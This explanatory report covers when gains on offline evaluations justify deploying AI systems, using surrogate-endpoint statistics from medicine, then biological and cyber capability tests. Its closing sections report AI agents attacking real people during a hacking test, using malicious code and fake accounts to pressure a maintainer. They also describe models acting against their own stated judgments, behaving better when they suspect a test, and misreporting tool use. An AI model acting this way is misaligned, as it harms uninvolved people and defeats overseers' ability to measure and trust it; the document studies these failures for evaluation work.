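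## Calculating how large a gain on the indicator justifies deployment

People who survive a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that when this was tested, the drugs reduced survival.

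Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial had randomized only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, so everyone who died on the drugs had first done well on the indicator.

An evaluator whose AI system has improved an indicator needs to know how large the improvement must be before the outcome is likely to improve too. Statisticians can calculate this, but they need data from many earlier trials.

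### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that an indicator counts as a surrogate endpoint only if a test of whether the treatment affects the indicator is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) sets out the four conditions that researchers use to check this. Let Z be the treatment a patient gets, S the indicator and Y the outcome. Then f(Y | S) is the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given value of the indicator.

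- The treatment affects the indicator: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S)
- The treatment affects the outcome: f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y)
- The indicator predicts the outcome: f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y)
- Once the indicator is known, the treatment adds nothing to the prediction: f(Y | S, Z) = f(Y | S)

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the treatment's whole effect to show up in the indicator. The heart drugs almost certainly did not meet it. Fewer extra beats were associated with better survival, so the drugs must have caused the additional deaths in some other way.

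The conditions are hard to apply even to a good indicator. A trial that meets the second one has already shown an effect on the outcome, so there is little need for an indicator. The fourth requires proof that no effect remains after accounting for the indicator, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. Buyse and colleagues tried the conditions on two large ovarian cancer trials, where the time until the cancer progressed correlated with survival time at 0.94. The indicator still failed, because the drugs' effect on survival just missed statistical significance. An alternative measure, the proportion of the effect on survival that the indicator explains, came to 134%, which a true proportion can't do.

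### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can raise an indicator that goes with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the surrogate paradox and showed that several earlier definitions of a surrogate don't rule it out. Suppose a clinic network tests an assistant that prompts clinicians to write complete notes. The figures are invented:

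| | Treatment failures, complete notes | Treatment failures, incomplete notes | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 5 of 500 (1%) | 15 of 500 (3%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |
| With the assistant | 16 of 800 (2%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The assistant raises the share of complete notes from 50% to 80%, and patients with complete notes do better both with and without the assistant. From the first row, the network would expect failures to fall to 1.4% (80% of patients at a 1% risk and 20% at 3%). Failures instead rise to 2.4% because the assistant also adds one percentage point of risk for everyone, perhaps by keeping clinicians at the screen when they should be examining the patient.

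*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for judging whether this could happen. The first is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the indicator, as in the table. The second is whether something else, such as how careful the clinician is, explains the link between indicator and outcome. The third is whether the treatment improves the indicator in the wrong people. For example, an assistant might complete the notes of patients with colds when complete notes matter only for patients with several illnesses. An evaluator can ask all three questions before collecting data, though the answers are a matter of judgement.

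Approving drugs on indicators has had mixed results. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) contrasts two American approvals. Jardiance won approval because it lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes, and two years later researchers found that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. Aducanumab won approval because it cleared plaque from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but according to the paper it didn't help patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

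### Trial-level surrogacy

Buyse and colleagues proposed comparing whole trials instead of individual patients. For each past trial, researchers calculate the treatment's effects on the indicator and on the outcome, then check how well the first predicts the second across trials. The usual measure is R², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the indicator effects explain. A high R² is evidence of trial-level surrogacy.

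An indicator can predict individual patients' outcomes well but hardly predict a treatment's effect across trials. Some people with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, and sometimes the surgeon then finds no tumour left. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reviews 12 trials with 11,955 patients who had this kind of treatment. Those whose tumour had disappeared relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But the number of extra tumours a new drug cleared was almost no help in predicting whether its patients would do better in the long run (trial-level R² of 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25).

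One explanation is that patients with milder disease tend both to lose the tumour and to live longer, whichever drug they take. Doctors also react to the indicator. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumour remains, those patients may catch up. (Using detection rates to judge colonoscopy software carries a similar risk.)

Other indicators pass this test. Among drugs given after surgery for one type of breast cancer, a drug's effect on the time to relapse predicted its effect on survival with an R² of 0.85. Measuring relapse instead of survival could roughly halve the length of a trial, because it takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die.

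Prentice's fourth condition and trial-level surrogacy are independent of each other, as Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves with two constructed cases. To illustrate the first, suppose four assistants affect patients only by making notes longer:

| Assistant | Effect on note length | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −1 |

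Longer notes help the next clinician where assistants A and C are used, but take time away from patients where B and D are used. Each assistant meets Prentice's condition because its whole effect passes through the notes. But the chance of harm is 50% whether the notes grow by 1 or by 2, so note length is useless as an indicator for deciding which assistant to deploy.

In the opposite case, every assistant raises the average audit score and the average recovery score by the same amount, but auditors score individual visits erratically. The gain in audit scores then predicts the gain in recovery perfectly. Prentice's condition still fails, because each visit's score reflects the patient's care so poorly that knowing whether the clinician had the assistant still helps predict the patient's recovery.

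Someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs trial-level evidence, because they are choosing an intervention, not predicting which patients will do well. Organisations that pay for drugs have begun to require such evidence. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, quote British guidance that relying only on an association among patients "is not sufficient".

R² alone doesn't give a decision rule, and Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) considered its value hard to interpret. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, they proposed calculating the smallest effect on the indicator that would predict an effect on the outcome. If a new drug's effect on the indicator exceeds this threshold, the drug probably works. Otherwise, it needs a trial that measures the outcome.

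### Past releases as trials

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies the same idea to companies that constantly change their AI products. Each change, such as a new prompt or a different model, counts as one trial. The indicator is the change's effect in an offline evaluation, where the old and new versions answer the same kinds of test questions. The outcome is the change's effect in a live test, where the company gives the new version to a random group of users.

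The main example is an AI agent that answers customers' questions. The indicator is the percentage of its replies that a grader judges correct. The outcome is the percentage of customers whose problem is solved, meaning that they don't need a human and don't come back within seven days. Schultzberg assumes these illustrative settings, in percentage points:

| | Offline evaluation | Live test |
|---|---|---|
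| Average true effect of a change | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of true effects between changes | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance from chance error in each measurement | 1 | 0.09 |

The true effects have an R² of 0.6. A company that simply compared its past offline results with its live results would find a much weaker relationship, because chance error in both measurements blurs it. The observed figure is the true one multiplied by the share of real variation in each measurement:

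0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". The company can correct for it by subtracting the known error variances before calculating R². In simulations with 200 past changes and chance error as large as the real variation, this removed most of the bias, but the estimate of R² was still typically off by about 0.17.

### The release rule

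The company can now use the relationship to judge a new change whose live effect it hasn't measured. It first needs the covariance between the two true effects, which is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) ≈ 0.465. If the offline evaluation shows a gain of x points, the best prediction of the live effect is

predicted effect = 0.05 + (0.465/5) × (x − 0.5)

The 5 is the variance of true offline effects plus the variance of the measurement error. The calculation must remove error from the past data but include error in the new measurement, because the company will act on a noisy figure. The noisier that measurement is, the closer the prediction stays to the average of 0.05.

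The true live effect will differ from the prediction. If the effects follow a normal distribution, its standard deviation around the prediction is

√(0.09 − 0.465²/5) ≈ 0.216

Suppose the company accepts a 10% risk that a released change does no good or does harm. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the predicted effect has to be at least 1.28 × 0.216 ≈ 0.277 points. Solving for x gives the threshold:

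x = 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05) / 0.093 ≈ 2.94

By the same reasoning, the chance that a change would help falls to 10% at an offline loss of 3.02 points. The company therefore releases changes that gain at least 2.94 points (about 14% of changes), rejects those that lose at least 3.02 (about 6%), and runs a live test on the other 80%.

A gain of 2 points on the indicator still leaves about a 19% chance that the change doesn't help. Without any evaluation, the chance would be 43%, because the average change in this example barely helps.

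The threshold depends heavily on R² and on how much risk the company accepts:

| R² | 5% risk limit | 10% risk limit | 20% risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.28 points (0.5% released) | 4.84 points (2.6%) | 3.09 points (12.4%) |
| 0.6 | 3.79 points (7.1%) | 2.94 points (13.7%) | 1.92 points (26.3%) |
| 0.9 | 2.35 points (20.3%) | 1.85 points (27.3%) | 1.23 points (37.1%) |

A hospital would probably want a stricter limit. With an R² of 0.6 and a 1% risk limit, the required gain is about 5.4 points, which only about 1.5% of changes would reach. Adding test questions lowers the required gain, but only up to a point. Halving the standard error of the offline evaluation lowers the required gain at a 10% risk limit from 2.94 to 2.36 points, while doubling the error raises it to 5.18.

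### When the grader favours one version

Adding test questions can't correct for a grader whose error rates differ between the two versions. Companies often use a language model as the grader because it can mark thousands of answers cheaply. Suppose it passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version's style is unfamiliar, and fails 95% of the bad answers from each.

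| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really good | 63% | 65% |
| Good answers the grader passes | 0.90 × 63 = 56.70% | 0.87 × 65 = 56.55% |
| Bad answers the grader passes | 0.05 × 37 = 1.85% | 0.05 × 35 = 1.75% |
| Total pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The grader shows a true gain of 2.0 points as a loss of 0.25. If it had recognised 90% of good answers from both versions, it would have shown a gain of 1.7 points. That understatement is harmless as long as the grader shrinks every change by the same proportion.

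The error can also go the other way, since language models tend to favour text that they wrote themselves.

Schultzberg recommends having people mark a sample of answers from both versions to check whether the grader is equally accurate on each. To measure a 3-point difference in how often the grader recognises good answers, with a standard error of 1 point, people would have to identify about 2,000 good answers from each version.

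### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole method on public data from 183 experiments run by Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline conveyed the article's content, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

Both measurements were fairly precise, so measurement error wasn't the reason for the weak correlation. Gains in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in gains in clicks (R² = 0.023 after correcting for measurement error). The calculated threshold for release was a gain of 134 points, but the largest possible gain is 100, so all 183 changes would have gone to a live test.

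This result is reassuring about the rule, which led to no releases when the indicator was poor. It is weak evidence against AI graders in general, because clarity was unlikely to predict clicks. A headline that withholds information may well attract more clicks.

Companies have reported stronger relationships when the indicator matched the outcome better. *A/B Agent* (2026), which describes a system that proposes product changes, found a correlation of 0.67 (an R² of about 0.45) between an AI grader's overall score for a proposal and its result in a live test. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a "strong correlation" between simulated and real results at Nubank, a digital bank. To calculate a threshold, a company would still need the variances and error rates behind these correlations.

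Even a good threshold covers only the outcome it was set for. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company's teams reverse about 42% of launched experiments to prevent damage to secondary measures, such as crash rates or the length of listening sessions. No offline evaluation had flagged those problems. A clinic network that set a threshold for treatment failures could similarly miss a rise in waiting times or unnecessary referrals.

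### Too few past trials

The calculation so far assumes that the company knows the true averages, variances and R², but in practice it has to estimate them. Schultzberg simulated companies that set a 5% risk limit and had 100 past changes to learn from. On average, only 3.3% of the changes they released were harmful or useless, but one company in five exceeded its limit. With 400 past changes, 6% of companies exceeded it. In the worst case, almost 17% of the released changes were harmful or useless.

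A clinic network has far fewer than 100 trials of AI assistants to draw on. Suppose it found ten, all large enough to measure both effects almost perfectly, and they showed an R² of 0.6. The true R² could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.89. With the other settings from the customer-service example, the threshold would be between 1.9 and 10 points. A network that observed a gain of 5 points couldn't tell whether that was more than enough to justify deployment or far too little.

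Splitting trials into smaller units can help when there are too few for the method. Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, so they treated each treatment centre in the two largest as a separate trial, which gave them 50 units. Penda could do the same with its 16 clinics, but they all used the same assistant, so comparing them would show how the relationship varies between clinics, not between assistants.

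Hsiao and colleagues offer evaluators with a single earlier trial a way to calculate how much the link between indicator and outcome would have to change before the new treatment became harmful. In the invented example of complete notes, the old link predicted that failures would fall by 0.6 percentage points. Any side effect that added more than 0.6 points of risk would outweigh that benefit, and the assistant added one point. Their method generates many plausible versions of the link and counts how often the predicted effect is harmful. The evaluator still has to decide which versions are plausible, so the method can test how fragile a decision is but can't provide the missing evidence.

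### The surrogate index

Evaluators with few trials may still have plenty of ordinary patient records. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to use such records to combine several indicators into one prediction of the outcome. A clinic network might find that, among its past patients, each percentage point fewer treatment errors went with 0.02 points fewer treatment failures. Each extra point in the share of patients who felt better on day 3 might go with 0.05 points fewer. If a short trial then showed that an assistant cut errors by 7 points and raised the day-3 figure by 2, the predicted reduction in failures would be

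7 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.24 points

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California whose effects researchers had followed for nine years. They combined employment, earnings and welfare data from the first six quarters, and used data from three other sites to estimate how these related to later employment. Their estimate was close to the long experiment's, with a standard error 35% smaller.

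The method needs three assumptions. Assignment to the programme must be random, or as good as random. The indicators must relate to the outcome in the same way in the old records as in the new trial. And the programme must affect the outcome only through the indicators, which is Prentice's fourth condition. Adding indicators makes this last assumption more believable, because it leaves fewer ways for the programme to affect the outcome without going through an indicator. But no one can test the assumption if the old records don't show who was treated and the new trial doesn't measure the outcome. An index built from heartbeat records would have predicted that encainide saved lives, when the drug actually increased deaths.

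Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indexes that have matched long-term results in several past experiments. For AI in clinics, researchers would first have to run such experiments.

### Interventions that are too different

Past trials are useful only if the new system resembles the ones in them. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the method, and in medicine it has failed even between trials in the same disease. In ten older trials in advanced bowel cancer, the R² between a drug's effect on the time until the cancer grew and its effect on survival was 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues, in their 2022 review, point out that patients had gained access to more treatments once their cancer started growing again, which can weaken the link. They add that a drug that works in a new way may not follow the old relationship.

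Evidence of harm in one group of patients doesn't automatically apply to another either. The heart-drug trial had enrolled only people with a recent heart attack and frequent extra heartbeats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far in applying its results to patients with quite different heart conditions.

Rewording an AI assistant's alerts and changing its underlying model are probably different kinds of intervention, and analysing them together can create a relationship that doesn't exist within either kind. Suppose a network's wording changes lower both the indicator and the outcome by 3 points on average, while its new models raise both by 3. Within each kind, the effects on the indicator and the outcome vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and are unrelated. R² is then zero within each kind but 0.81 when the network combines them. The combined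 data show only that new models did better than wording changes, which doesn't help the network choose between two new models.

Schultzberg considers the most extreme form of pooling to be validating a benchmark across models of very different ability and then using it to judge small changes to one product. Kim and Yoon's correlation between exam scores and clinical tasks pools models in this way, so it would be a poor basis for a release threshold. Schultzberg simulated a milder case, combining one kind of change whose R² was 0.72 with another whose R² was 0.02, which gave a pooled R² of 0.27. With a 5% risk limit, the pooled rule released nearly 10% of changes of the kind with the lower R², and 10.6% of those released did no good.

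The remedy is to define the types of intervention before looking at the results and analyse each type separately, but this worsens the shortage of trials. When Schultzberg divided the 183 headline experiments by type, each group had between 9 and 27 experiments, too few to establish a relationship in any group.

Two features of clinical data can make an indicator look better than it is. First, the method assumes that chance errors in the indicator and the outcome are unrelated. This is plausible when a company tests its indicator offline and its outcome on live users, but a clinical trial usually measures both in the same patients, so if one group happens to include sicker people, both will look worse. In simulations where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 appeared as 0.98. Buyse and colleagues' model allows for this correlation, so a hospital should use it. Second, developers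 may run trials only on systems that have already passed some offline check. In Schultzberg's example, this selection makes a true R² of 0.6 appear as 1.

### Limiting the size of a harm as well as its chance

The release rule limits the probability that a change does no good, but doesn't account for how bad the harm would be. Suppose two updates to an assistant each have a 5% chance of harming patients. If the first goes wrong, one more patient in 1,000 has to return to the clinic, and if the second goes wrong, one more in 1,000 dies. The rule would allow both updates or neither.

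The outcome is also an average over all users. An update that prevented many return visits but gave dangerous advice about newborns could pass easily, because newborns are a small share of patients. A clinic network would need separate limits for the patient groups it is most worried about, and it would have less past data for each group.

An evaluator can rewrite the rule to limit the chance of a serious loss. At the 2.94-point threshold in Schultzberg's example, the normal distribution implies a 0.1% chance that a change lowers the share of solved problems by more than about 0.4 points. But this figure depends on the far end of the distribution, where hardly any past cases exist to check it. When Schultzberg ran a simulation in which one change in five followed a different and weaker relationship, 26% of released changes did no good, although the rule was meant to limit that share to 10%.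 The estimate of R² was nearly correct, so an evaluator could not have detected the problem from it.

Under the same distribution, a loss of 2 points is more than ten standard deviations below the prediction, which makes it practically impossible. But the distribution describes changes the company has already tried. If none of them had ever caused a disaster, the formula would give the next change almost no chance of causing one. The 63 deaths among patients on encainide and flecainide are a reason not to rely on the formula to rule out disasters.

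For now, it is safer for a hospital to use the calculation to choose which systems to test in a trial than to use it to skip the trial. A software company that live-tests 80% of its changes loses a few weeks on each one tested, but it keeps collecting the outcome data it needs to check the rule. A clinic network like Penda's can't run a large enough trial on its own, so the temptation to release on the indicator alone is much stronger in medicine, even though far fewer past trials exist there to justify doing so.

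## Judging systems whose worst outcomes cannot be awaited

Schultzberg's release rule requires past changes whose effects on the outcome have been measured. Few or no such cases exist for the harms that most worry AI developers and governments. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack on a country's hospitals. An autonomous agent might harm people its operator never meant it to affect.

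No one can correlate an indicator with an outcome that never varies. If a developer has released 20 models and none has led to a mass-casualty attack, the outcome is zero for all 20, so the correlation formula divides by zero. The clean record is also weak evidence of safety. By the reasoning behind the 3/N rule, it is compatible with a 14% chance of disaster for each model released.

Acting on an indicator can also hide whether it works. Suppose a high score leads a developer to add safeguards, and these prevent an attack. The record then shows a high score followed by no harm, just as it would after a false alarm.

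Evaluators have three main substitutes for outcome data, and each depends on assumptions that are hard to check:

| Substitute | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a necessary ability | Whether the model can do something an attack would require | Every route to the harm requires that ability, and the model shows its full ability in the test |
| Uplift study | How much better people do a related task with the model's help | The task and the participants resemble a real attack and real attackers |
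| Expert estimate | What experts think a test score implies about the chance of harm | Experts know how often abilities turn into attacks |

If a model fails a test of an ability that a danger requires, evaluators can rule that danger out. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and evaluators have to rely on the other two.

### Expert knowledge and laboratory work

Biology has the clearest comparison between an ability test and an uplift study. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. From those scores alone, one might expect a novice with o3 to do well in a laboratory.

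Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with safety training but no technical instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

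The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though even that difference could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

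Because so few people finished, the trial was too small to support many further conclusions. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

### Why the test and the trial disagree

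The two results are compatible because one test measures what a model knows and the other measures what a beginner can do with it. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues found much the same in their medical trial with members of the public.

Some of the gap came from the models' own mistakes, though another common explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skills that text can't teach. Participants in both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because of the manual skill involved, and more than half of the control group managed it. The models did badly on a more intellectual task, analysing genetic sequences, and often got the sequences wrong.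 A general knowledge test may barely cover such work.

The trial could make an attack look either easier or harder than it is. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, all of which would help a novice. But real attackers could work in teams, take longer than eight weeks or already have some training. The trial also measures an average, while the danger comes from the few most capable of those who would try, and a group of 77 students may not include anyone like them.

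The tested models are also out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer biology systems make fewer errors in sequence analysis. No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested a model from late 2026.

Several companies didn't wait for such a trial. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 these companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. The Active Site result doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary. Its range includes an effect of 2.6 times, and whether even 1.4 times is tolerable depends on how likely an attack was to begin with, which an uplift study doesn't measure.

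### Simulated networks

In cybersecurity, evaluators can give a model the whole task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks for a model to break into. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and that AISI sees such abilities increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

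AISI then worked for five months with the security firm SpecterOps on a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

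Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of ability, despite the small sample. If the true success rate were below 78%, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%.

However, the conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI's earlier ranges also had no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that sets off many can do well in such a test and still get caught in a real company.

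Results on other tests are less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges in a set using real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

Both kinds of test matter because OpenAI defines its highest level of cyber danger, "Critical", in two ways. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second definition, and AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. Irregular's challenges are closer to the first definition, for which the evidence is weaker.

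### The rise in real attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tracks the outcome that these tests are meant to anticipate. Its reports, and press coverage of them, can be set beside the test results:

| 2026 | Simulated networks | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| April | A model finishes The Last Ones for the first time | – |
| 22 September | – | Software makers are issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks |
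| 3 November | – | Still no rise in exploitation to match the flaws being found |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | – |
| 24 November | – | NCSC reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |

The September and early November entries come from *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) and *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The last comes from *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). If the increase did begin in September, the agency did not announce it until late November, so even the outcome data arrive late.

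A model beat the first range about five months before the rise in attacks began, as we would expect if the range were a useful leading indicator. But this is a single sequence of events, and the attackers didn't need the ability that Zero Energy tests, which is breaking into a hardened network. The NCSC found that they were exploiting no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. They combined automated hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models.

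For these ordinary attacks, the easier range would have been the better indicator. An official who waited for a model to beat the hardest range would have received the warning roughly two months after the rise began. The spread of the hacking software might also explain the rise better than any improvement in the models. The NCSC gave no count of attacks in that announcement, so nobody can use it to calculate how many more attacks to expect when a model completes another ten steps.

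The absence of new kinds of attack doesn't show that the Zero Energy result was a false alarm either. The models that beat Zero Energy have safeguards in public use, and attackers may have had enough easy targets. A better test will come when models without safeguards can do the same. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open models lagged the leading ones by 6 to 10 months, and the gap later narrowed. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. If the 6-to-10-month lag held, an open model would reach GPT-6.2 Astra's level between about May and September 2027.

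### What a model says and what it does

An attacker's intentions are separate from the model's abilities, but when an agent acts on its own, evaluators also need to know what it will choose to do. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes testing whether models can do something from testing whether they will. The simplest way to test what a model will do is to describe a situation and ask it what would be right. An incident at AISI let researchers check how well such answers predict behaviour.

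In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, which had access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had described its targets as "personas", which suggested that it thought they were part of the exercise.

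*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that explained the attack by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone real.

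After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the rules. But its behaviour didn't change, and it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 additions. An evaluator who relied on the answers would have wrongly concluded that its behaviour had greatly improved.

An explicit order worked much better than facts about the target. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

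Six of the seven models in this comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. They suggest that training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't test this explanation.

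Developers can read their own models' private reasoning, which is a more direct check than asking the models questions. But depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any reasoning about real harm. Some of that reasoning was also poor. Mythos 5 often concluded that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions could miss an attack if the model has wrongly concluded that it is harmless.

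### Models that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The researchers think this improvement is partly due to the model suspecting a test of its conduct, a possibility that appeared more often in its reasoning.

A little arithmetic shows how much suspicion can distort a result. Let p be the rate of misbehaviour when a model believes the situation is real, q the rate when it suspects a test of its conduct, and s the share of test runs in which it is suspicious. The evaluator then observes

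observed rate = s × q + (1 − s) × p

Suppose two models both misbehave 20% of the time when they think the situation is real and 2% when they suspect a test. The older one is suspicious in 10% of runs and the newer one in 90%:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test | 10% of runs | 90% of runs |
| Observed misbehaviour | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| Misbehaviour when it believes the situation is real | 20% | 20% |

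The newer model appears almost five times as safe, though the two models would behave identically in real use. Looking only at the runs in which the model's output doesn't mention a test may not correct for this, because a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also raise its rate of misconduct. Models tend to behave well when they think their conduct is being examined, but they may not hold back if they believe their targets are imaginary. Mythos 5 often justified its actions on those grounds. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra readily recognises simulations, so its attack rate against real targets could be lower, but it could also be just as high.

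Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Models sometimes mistakenly say this in real use, as Mythos 5 did in July. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is in a simulation deserves much less weight.

### Tests built from user traffic

Building a test from real use can make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes this approach. Researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. They then check the new replies for misbehaviour, such as lying about which tools the model used. Because the messages came from real users, they contain few of the clues that give away an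 invented scenario.

The method is meant to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after release, and it can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. In one case, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator but presented the result as if it had run a search. Unlike a mass-casualty attack, this kind of misbehaviour is common enough for a developer to compare the predicted and actual rates within weeks.

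The method is far weaker for rare and serious acts. If 100,000 replayed conversations contain no example of a certain behaviour, its true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which is 3,000 cases a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Old conversations also show what people asked of the old model, and people may use a more capable one for different things. Long tasks are even harder to replay, because the new model may act differently at the first step, and someone then has to simulate everything that follows. A sample of ordinary chats would probably not contain anything like the attack on the software maintainer.

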